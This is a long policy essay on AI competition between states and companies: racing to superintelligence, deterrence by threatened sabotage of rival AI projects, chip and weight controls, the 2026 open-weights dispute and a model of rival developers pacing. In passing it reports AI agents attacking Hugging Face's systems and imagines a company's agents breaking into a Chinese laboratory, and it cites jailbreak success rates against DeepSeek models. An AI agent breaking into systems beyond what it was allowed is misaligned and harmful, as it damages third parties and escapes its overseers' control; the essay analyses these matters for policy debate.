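The supporter could instead admit the risk and argue that holding back is worse. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build it, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, leading either to Chinese dominance or to an AI that nobody controls. If the United States considers all these outcomes equally bad, it should go ahead. But the example leaves out war. If going ahead also carried a separate 12% risk of a ruinous war, its total risk would be about 21%, and holding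 back would be slightly safer.

Despite the threat to democracy, a supporter of the race might prefer an unaccountable American owner of superintelligence to a Chinese one. That position is consistent, but it is no longer a defence of liberal democracy. Congress could also pass laws in advance about whom a superintelligence must obey, though a race would leave it little time.

The remaining issue is whether states can trust each other. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI because it would need the very largest data centres. They cite research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that states can control a technology more easily if its military and civilian forms look different and it is not already used throughout the economy. But the companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell chatbots and coding tools, and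 they use the same data centres for superintelligence work and commercial products. An inspector might therefore be unable to tell a superintelligence project from the training of next year's commercial model.

The size of the data centre may also become a poor clue. If the computing power needed for training kept falling sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a project that needed 100,000 chips today would need fewer than 3,000 in two years. Katzke and Futerman, who argue for an agreement, acknowledge that better algorithms could make control harder, so their argument also supports reaching an agreement soon.

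The trap argument works well against someone who expects superintelligence to bring sudden, total dominance and assumes that rivals understand this. It does not apply to a government that only wants better technology than its competitors. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this, and they described the second view as the dominant one in American politics at the time.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

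*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that states should deter one another from trying to dominate through AI. It calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each expects the other to retaliate. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang later became Meta's head of AI.

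Under MAIM, a state threatens to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas a nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it happens. If every state expects its project to be disabled, none has much reason to attempt one. The threats escalate from covert sabotage, such as damaging a training run, to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a last resort. Each step shows how worried the threatening state is and gives its rival a chance to stop.

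Such a system needs some preparation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* calls for clear rules on escalation, openness about AI facilities, and data centres built away from cities. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article in Time by the proposal's supporters, also urges the United States to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks and to announce that it would respond to any rival's bid for superintelligence.

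Critics quickly questioned whether a state could see enough of a rival's progress to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that AI development is hard to observe and that sudden advances could surprise other states. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, feared that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack a project that was not close to success. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM, and that their proposal includes inspections to reduce them.

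The reply is partly right, because without any agreed rules a frightened state might attack on even worse information. But under MAIM, states would also prepare attacks in advance and treat them as legitimate, so a mistake about a rival's progress could become dangerous sooner. The inspections would help a great deal, but a state that agreed to them would already be cooperating.

### Whether sabotage would work

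Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy targets. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and produce so much heat that they are hard to hide underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself better, but that would take money and time it would rather spend on getting ahead.

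A harder problem is that the threat of sabotage may not deter a determined state. Rehman and colleagues note that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as it would in an attack, namely the programme itself, so it might as well try. Suppose that a state values superintelligence at 100 and would spend 20 on the attempt. If sabotage would stop it 70% of the time, the attempt is worth 30 − 20 = 10 on average, so the state goes ahead. At 90%, the attempt is worth 10 − 20 = −10, so it gives up. The threat therefore deters such a state only if sabotage is very likely to succeed or the attempt is very expensive.

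Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even if it failed to deter a rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less alarming research methods. If it ignored every warning, other states would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't explain what these steps would be, and few options short of missile strikes would remain once cyberattacks had failed.

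Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have the same worry. They note that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, targeted damage, even in wars between states that are good at them, and that AI could help developers repair their software. If data centres became very hard to hack, states would be left with only military force. They also expect MAIM to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it, because researchers can still improve algorithms after an attack wrecks a data centre. A delay could be valuable if people used it to make AI safer or reach an agreement, but each side might also use it to train AI systems to work against the other.

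Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts show that states sometimes use force to prevent a rival from gaining a dangerous technology. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China could each respond to a strike on a data centre with a far more destructive attack.

### Where to draw the line

Deterrence works only if a state has some idea of what would provoke an attack. Several critics said that MAIM lacks a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI entirely by themselves. They also argue that the line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has used a cyberattack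 to take down the American power grid.

AI research will probably approach this line gradually. Anthropic needed internal records to work out that Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development. A foreign intelligence service would find it much harder to tell whether the figure was 26% or 90%, and might have to guess whether people still made the important decisions.

Timing makes the problem worse. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that fully automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary. An earlier line would be safer but would also forbid more of the work that companies already do and profit from.

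Unlike a government laboratory, a private company could automate its research for commercial reasons and provoke a foreign attack on its country without any official having decided to race. A government that took MAIM seriously would therefore have to watch its own companies closely, and perhaps stop them from crossing a line it had agreed on with a rival state.

Accidents could also look like sabotage, because a victim may not know at first who attacked it, as happened with Hugging Face. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on the victim identifying the attacker, because the risk of sabotage from anyone can deter a project. That may be true of deterrence, but blaming the wrong attacker could still endanger peace. If a private company's agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might think that Washington had taken the first step on the escalation ladder.

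### Whether the United States and China are in an arms race

Both the case for racing and the case for sabotage assume that rivals want to be first to superintelligence. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could help cause one. If American leaders say they must beat China, Chinese leaders have reason to fear what the United States would do after winning. They may then speed up their own work, and American leaders can cite this as proof that they were right.

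Donald Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Companies use similar language when they want something from the government. OpenAI has argued that some rules, including those on copyrighted material, would hurt the United States in its race with China. In his August 2026 essay on personal superintelligence, Mark Zuckerberg called for action to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

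Ó hÉigeartaigh more recently concluded that people associated with the United States had created and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They compare this with earlier cases in which groups with private information about a foreign threat exaggerated it for their own gain. Some people who tell the story may sincerely believe it, and the companies' interest in it does not make it false.

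Governments' actions are better evidence of whether states are racing than companies' statements are. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that there was no race to AGI yet, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many of their best models. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar view in October 2026, finding less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and noting that the United States had repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. A government would be unlikely to do that if it believed its survival depended on winning.

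Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Private companies have committed so much money to AI that a race would not need government funding. A Chinese company might publish its models to win customers abroad while still wanting to catch up as fast as possible. Rendall and colleagues also judge China mainly by what it says and does in public, which would reveal little about a secret programme. The evidence fits an intense commercial race with some military interest better than it fits an arms race, but an arms race could still develop.

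Such a race would be dangerous even if nobody planned to attack. Rendall and colleagues explain that states can count missiles but cannot easily measure a rival's AI, so each side may overestimate its own strength. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already disabled some of its weapons. If AI also gave leaders less time to decide, they might leave more decisions to machines, possibly including whether to launch nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist, is less worried about nuclear deterrence because he thinks states could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But leaders who wrongly feared a first strike could still act too quickly in a crisis.

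A state can make a rival safer without trusting it. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues suggest similarly sharing methods for keeping AI under control. A country would lose little by sharing them if they did not also make AI more capable.

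### Washington's bargain with the companies

In 2026 the American government mostly left the development of advanced AI to private companies. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before their release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

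In the one-page accord, each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to prevent them from breaking into computer systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor or evaluator will check that these controls work. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

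Outside auditors could find faults that a company had missed or preferred to ignore. But the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits and both claim to have kept their promise. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards. They also accepted that the government might later turn these measures into law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

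The companies that signed the AI accord with Trump did not promise to slow down. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text, which makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely". This does not reduce the pressure to compete. A developer that cuts corners to keep up could safely stop only if it saw its rivals' audits or trusted a common auditor. The accord also does nothing about people who download a model and remove its safeguards.

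On the day of the accord, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and gave officials 60 days to propose a definition. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state cannot deter a rival with a threshold as vague as "AGI". If American officials use "super intelligence" for the chatbot on a government website, that term will be no more useful than "AGI" as a red line. Foreign analysts will also find it harder to tell whether an American statement about "super intelligence" is a boast or a warning.

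In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, a choice that other countries may notice. The force will coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. It must also report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about early February 2027. These two tasks could conflict if the force concluded that staying ahead was itself one of the main risks.

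On 25 September, a few days before the accord, the US government took a small step towards negotiation by announcing a dialogue with China about advanced AI and a channel for discussing incidents, as Axios reported. Talks like these do not limit what either country can build. But if a private company's agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, the channel would give the US government a chance to explain before China chose its response. The US government would first have to hear about the break-in from the company, which might be as slow to notice it as OpenAI was with Hugging Face.

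## Restricting access or preparing for wide access

A government that worries about what private actors might do with powerful AI can try to keep most of them from getting it, a policy called *non-proliferation*. Or it can assume that many people will have it before long and build up *resilience*, society's capacity to prevent, absorb and repair harm. Most proposals include some of both. Their supporters disagree about how long restriction can work and what its drawbacks are.

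### Controlling chips

Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. A country that controls the supply can limit how capable a rival's best models become. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei called restricting China's access to chips the most direct way to stop it from building stronger models than the United States, because China can make few such chips itself.

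A leaked draft of the Biden administration's January 2025 export rule would have limited approved data centres in many countries to a size about 12 months behind the largest, according to Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know*. The government rescinded the rule that May.

The controls that remained had large gaps. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the model concerned. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, a loophole that American officials addressed only in November. Smuggling is also a problem, and the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of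 illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips.

Even a perfect chip embargo would mainly delay the training of new frontier models and would do much less to stop people from running existing ones.

### Guarding the weights

A developer can keep thieves from getting a complete model by storing its weights on isolated computers, giving few employees access to them and watching for attempts to copy them. This protection lasts until somebody else builds an equivalent model, which may take only months, so it is most useful for a model far ahead of its rivals.

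Keeping a model's weights secret fails if one employee sells the file or a foreign intelligence service breaks in, and few companies could yet keep out a determined state. Secrecy also doesn't prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. Several American agencies, including the National Security Agency, warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were distilling models on an industrial scale, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

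### Vetting the customers

A developer can also sell a model widely but reserve its most dangerous functions for people it has checked. Anthropic warned in April 2026 that Claude Mythos was very good at finding software flaws, and strictly limited its release. In September, OpenAI restricted some functions of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

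Restricting a powerful model to chosen organisations gives them time to find and repair flaws before most attackers can use it to look for them. The advantage ends when a less careful rival sells a model with the same ability or someone publishes an equivalent one. It can end sooner if a customer lends out an account or a fraudulent reseller passes the checks.

Vetting also leaves out many defenders. A large bank can apply for access and wait for approval, but a village clinic or a volunteer who maintains free software may not know that the programme exists. Hugging Face had the expertise, yet closed models blocked its requests while it was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents. A week-long approval process is also little help to a company whose servers are already under attack.

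### Limiting publication

Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, so a rule against publishing the most dangerous ones has to take effect before their release. The rule works only as long as every developer with a comparable model obeys it. The Biden administration's export rule covered some closed weights but exempted published ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this gap.

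In 2026 the country that publishes most of the strongest open models began to consider limits of its own. By late July, CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, was citing a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release. On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on advanced AI. CNAS thought the draft signalled a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open weights, and titled its analysis *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*

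ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes three thresholds, any one of which would bring a large model under the rules:

- **Training:** at least 10²⁶ operations, which no released Chinese model was known to have reached by 20 October.
- **Size:** at least two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had reached, including Kimi K3.
- **Rank:** a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

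A company would need a licence to export such a model's weights. The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to stop "non-state actors or malicious entities" from attacking critical infrastructure and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Amodei has a similar worry about open models.

China's draft AI export controls, which were open for public consultation until 15 November, may restrict less than they appear to. They exempt weights that are already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final rule. Companies could also design a model just below the size limit. The government promises easier procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licences, so it might approve nearly all of them. Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight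 ecosystem* that access through an API would stay outside the rules. Foreign customers might therefore rent models that they can now download, and a Chinese provider could then cut them off.

### Why AI is harder to contain than uranium

Nuclear non-proliferation is the usual model for policies that restrict access to AI. It has needed treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that it was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Unlike chips, model weights are not a bottleneck of this kind.

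| | Enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight | Mostly, though smugglers hide some | No |
| Can a holder copy it? | No | No | Yes, exactly and almost for free |
| Can a supplier get it back? | Sometimes, by seizing it | Sometimes, by seizing them | No, once they are public |
| How much does a given ability require? | About the same every year | Less every year | One copy |

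Falling costs make the comparison even less favourable. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), imagines that a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. At first, inspectors only have to watch a few large enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections become more intrusive and catch a smaller share of the bombs.

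The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that nobody can detect misuse of a model run at home or enforce safeguards on it, and that a system based on nuclear verification is therefore no longer sufficient.

### Using the delay to adapt

Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed ability. If a government wants to limit how many companies can train the world's best model, it can watch the largest data centres, because training the best model takes more and more chips. If it wants to stop novices from making smallpox, it has to restrict that ability permanently, even as the ability gets cheaper. Chip export controls may help with the first aim, but she considers them useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

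Toner therefore proposes treating the delay between the best models and widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments can lengthen the buffer by modestly delaying the spread of an ability or by forecasting its arrival. She supports the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private for a while, but objects to making non-proliferation a permanent goal.

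Suppose a closed model that can break into old hospital computers appears on 1 January. If open models stay four to seven months behind, an equivalent that attackers can download will appear between May and August. Suppose also that a country has 1,000 hospitals to protect and can secure 100 a month.

| Plan | Hospitals secured after a 4-month lag | After a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Start when the model appears | 400 | 700 |
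| Start 3 months earlier, after a good forecast | 700 | 1,000 |
| Start when it appears, but secure 250 a month | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Start 3 months late | 100 | 400 |

The time before attackers get a new model helps a country little if it spends most of that time deciding whether the danger is real. Preparing defenses faster can help as much as delaying the attackers. Defenders such as hospitals also need access to the model, or to repairs that somebody made with it, which is a reason to vet them quickly.

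Some defences fit into such a short time much better than others. These are rough judgements based on the kind of work involved.

| Defence | Could defenders finish it in 4 to 7 months? |
|---|---|
| Search widely used software for flaws and publish repairs | Much of it, because one repair serves every user |
| Install the repairs on old medical or factory equipment | Only in part, because someone may have to shut down or replace each machine |
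| Write a plan for recovering from a major cyberattack | Yes, though practising it takes longer |
| Screen orders for dangerous DNA | At willing companies, but probably not everywhere by law |
| Stockpile protective masks | In part, depending on factory capacity |
| Develop, test and distribute a new vaccine | No |
| Clean the air in most public buildings | No |

During the Covid pandemic, Western regulators first authorised a thoroughly tested vaccine about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. Most people then waited months longer for a dose. A seven-month buffer would have ended before anyone outside a trial received an injection.

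Defenders can prepare better by starting projects that take a long time before they know exactly which ability is coming. In 2025, Toner thought models were close enough to helping novices make known pathogens that preparations should begin. The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found that mid-2025 chatbots gave novices no clear benefit, so she may have been early. But masks and disease monitoring would also help against an ordinary pandemic, so little of this work would be wasted if the alarm proved false.

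Toner admits that adaptation might fail. Several new dangers could arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, leaving no buffer in which to adapt. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. Society has long experience of adapting to criminals with better tools, but it has never lived with uncontrolled machines that are more capable than any person.

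She suspects that many supporters of non-proliferation want something close to her own plan, such as a delay of a year or two before open release. But a law meant to keep an ability away from terrorists forever would be much more intrusive than one that delayed its publication.

### Whether restriction makes society more fragile

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that non-proliferation can make society less safe. If only a few companies may build or distribute powerful AI, they gain power over everyone else, and a fault in one widely used model can affect thousands of products at once. A thief, a corrupt executive or a government that takes over one of those companies also gets a lot of control.

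Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient than restrict access, and they would place defences close to where the harm occurs. When a model is asked for a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether the user wants to advertise shoes or steal a password, but an email service can check the sender's address, the links and whether thousands of identical messages were sent. These checks also work against emails written by a person or by a model without safeguards.

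Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a milder case for adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They noted that restricting AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. They proposed adaptation as a complement to restriction, which would leave room for short delays.

In June 2026, the US government switched off Anthropic's most powerful model, and Anthropic objected with much the same argument that supporters of open weights use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. The episode illustrates the danger of concentration, because a government could not have done the same to a model that customers already had on their own computers. Supporters of restriction might call the power to switch off a model a useful brake, but customers may see it as a single point of failure, since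 a dispute between officials and the provider can stop their business.

The argument that restricting access concentrates power works best against permanent licences that keep newcomers out. It is weaker against a six-month delay for one dangerous function, which gives incumbents much less power. Publishing weights doesn't spread power evenly either, because people with thousands of chips can do far more with the same model than people with one chip.

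### Harms that nobody can absorb

The case for relying on resilience is weakest in biology. Amodei expects defence against a pandemic weapon to take years even in the best case. If he is right, waiting for harm and then repairing it would be disastrous.

His objection is strong against relying on repair, but resilience also includes prevention. Toner suggests, for example, screening buyers of key biological services and materials. A killer with perfect instructions still needs DNA and laboratory equipment, which suppliers can count, unlike copies of a model's weights. Screening is also a restriction, but it doesn't require inspecting every computer.

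Screening may still miss a buyer who splits an order among several suppliers, or who makes the DNA at home. While these gaps remain, there is a good case for delaying the release of a model that gives novices substantial help with a pandemic weapon, even if the delay reduces competition somewhat. The case for delaying a model that writes better fraudulent emails is much weaker.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, with more openness for those with a better demonstrated safety record. Developers could then publish most models and keep a few private. But someone has to measure the danger correctly before release, because if a dangerous ability is discovered afterwards, the model is already on other people's computers. Amodei also mentions new training methods that may make open models safer. If developers could remove the knowledge needed for a biological weapon so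 that later training could not easily restore it, they could publish the rest of the model with less risk.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, reports suggested that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and IBM, signed an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported that Microsoft had shepherded the letter and that it had 235 signatories by 2 August.

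The signatories argue that open weights lower prices, let customers keep control of their data and stop a few companies from taking most of the gains. They concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They say relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure".

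Supporters of wide access compare open weights with open-source software, which many people can inspect and improve. The comparison is only partly convincing. Programmers can often find a fault by reading the code, but nobody can yet work out most of what a model's billions of parameters do. Even after a developer publishes a safer version of a model, an attacker can keep using the old one.

Google and OpenAI first abstained and then signed, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to refuse. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities were a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about terrorists, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and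 mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Neither side wants a ban, and both favour targeted action against unlawful copying. They mainly disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, and would settle the question by testing models before release.

On 4 August the White House told leading American developers that its voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that American open-weight models were also exempt, although officials might include them after a jump in ability. Only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would be tested. Both reports rely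 on unnamed sources, and the White House did not plan to publish the framework.

The exemption for open Chinese models changes little, because the US government cannot make a Chinese company wait for a voluntary American test and can test the model once it is public, as CAISI did with Kimi K3. The exemption for open American models is harder to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. Equally capable closed models are tested even though their developers could still withdraw them.

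The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers restriction the greater risk, because government could harm innovation and liberty by favouring closed systems. It cites the Hugging Face attack as a case where open models gave defenders useful flexibility. That is a fair point, although Cato wrongly names Claude as the attacker. The case shows that one company needed an open model for defence, but not that open models help defenders more often than attackers.

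The conservative Manhattan Institute worries more about dependence on China. It cites a 2025 test by CAISI in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. It notes that OpenAI's open-weight model resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model, so publishing the weights does not fully explain DeepSeek's weaknesses. It found no public evidence that China had planted a backdoor in a model.

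As a remedy, it proposes that American developers agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. In return, they would get the protection from competition law that they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. This could preserve an adaptation buffer while giving businesses an alternative to Chinese models, but it would also put pressure on the evaluators to approve each model in time for its scheduled release.

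Chinese models attract users in large part because they cost less. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a congressional report from November, which found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the tokens in American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) suggests that the American government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet standards for performance and safety. Such a subsidy could make safer models more common, but an attacker could still choose a less safe one.

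### Who gains from each position

Nearly every company in the dispute has money at stake.

| Party | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Opposes limits on open weights | Sells more chips when more people build and run models |
| Microsoft | Helped to organise the letter | Rents out computers that can run other companies' models |
| Meta | Signed the letter | Uses open models to attract developers while selling closed ones |
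| Google and OpenAI | Signed after first abstaining | Depend mainly on closed models, but also publish some open ones |
| Anthropic | Refused to sign | Sells closed models, and would face weaker Chinese rivals under tighter chip and distillation rules |
| Hugging Face, Mistral and Reflection | Signed the letter | Distribute or develop open models |
| Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere | Use Chinese open models | Pay less and can adapt the models to their own products |
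| Chinese developers | Publish many of their best models | Win foreign users who might not trust a closed Chinese service |

Cato and the Manhattan Institute have no models to sell, though both generally favour free markets. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia has an interest in there being as many models as possible. Anthropic's interest in closed models cannot fully explain its refusal to sign, because Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models and they signed.

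### Where legislation stands

Congress was considering several AI bills with different aims in late 2026. In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That month Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

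The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. House Republicans hoped to pass a bill co-written by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, before then. It would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the Democrat Lori Trahan was meanwhile rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she had worked on with Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than its own rules and would require more reports of safety incidents. Companies that used AI to help build successor systems would also have to disclose this and accept audits.

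At the start of December, members of both parties were trying to add chip export controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese developers from using them remotely. This would affect future frontier models more than the open models already in circulation.

The power to block a release would matter most for open weights. If a regulator finds a dangerous ability in a model that runs only on a company's servers, it can order the company to shut the model off, but it has to find the ability in a published model before anyone downloads it. An American regulator would also have no direct power over a developer in Beijing who released a model with the same ability a few months later.

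## Whether rival developers can slow down together

A company that delays its own model may only help a rival overtake it, unless the rival waits too. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies endorsed *pacing*, which means limiting AI development to a speed that safety work and institutions can match.

### Two companies that can change speed

In "Racing to the Precipice", each developer decides once how careful to be and cannot react to its rivals. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time.

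Each company picks a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest it can go). Safety, meaning the state of safety research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both companies' AI stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Once the leader's AI rises above that level, a disaster could happen at any moment, and the danger may grow as the gap between the leader's AI and safety widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, whichever was ahead.

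Until then, a company with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profit at the rate

exp(*αA* − *βB*).

Here *α* measures how much a company gains from its own progress, and *β* how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that *α* is larger, so both companies earn more when both advance.

Suppose, for illustration, that a year at full speed adds one unit of capability, *α* is 0.30, *β* is 0.20 and *g* is 0.5. If both companies race, each one's profit grows by *α* − *β*, or 10% a year. If both keep to the speed of safety, it grows by 5% a year without any danger. Slowing down together therefore costs each company 5 percentage points of growth, while racing costs it the yearly risk of losing everything. Two companies that are level with each other and with safety both prefer pacing if

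*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*),

where *λ* is the *effective hazard*, the constant yearly rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the real, changing danger. In this example the threshold is 5% a year.

Even above that threshold, the companies may keep racing. Suppose one is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race whatever it does. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it removes the danger until the rival catches up. But its own progress halves while its rival's does not, so its profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)*α*, or 15 percentage points a year. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above 15%.

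| Effective hazard per year | What both companies would prefer | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing | Only racing |
| 5% to 15% | Pacing | Racing or pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing | Only pacing |

When the hazard is between 5% and 15%, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. If the hazard is 8% and the companies discount future profits at 15% a year, pacing is worth 30% more to each than racing. Yet if each expects the other to race, neither gains by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing can hold if each company paces as long as the other does and threatens to race for ever if the other stops. Below 5%, the threat fails because both would rather race anyway.

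Companies give up less growth by holding back when safety research is faster. If *g* rises to 0.8, each company gives up only 2 points of growth by pacing, and the two thresholds fall to 2% and 6%. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that if the danger grows in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

Like the developers in Han and colleagues' model, these companies count only their own gains and losses. If racing carried a 4% chance of disaster each year, they would still prefer to race, even though the chance of disaster over ten years would be about one in three. Companies that also counted the harm to everyone else would agree sooner to slow down.

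They might also agree too late. A pause does not make existing models safe, so a leader already far above the safety level remains in danger until safety catches up. If the gap is large enough, the leader prefers to keep racing forever, even in conditions where it would have kept an earlier pact.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies often use a model internally for months before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay, *L*, before a company can see its rival's new capability. A company that breaks the pact can race for the whole delay before the other responds. By then it leads by (1 − *g*)*L*, and it keeps that lead even if its rival races from that point on.

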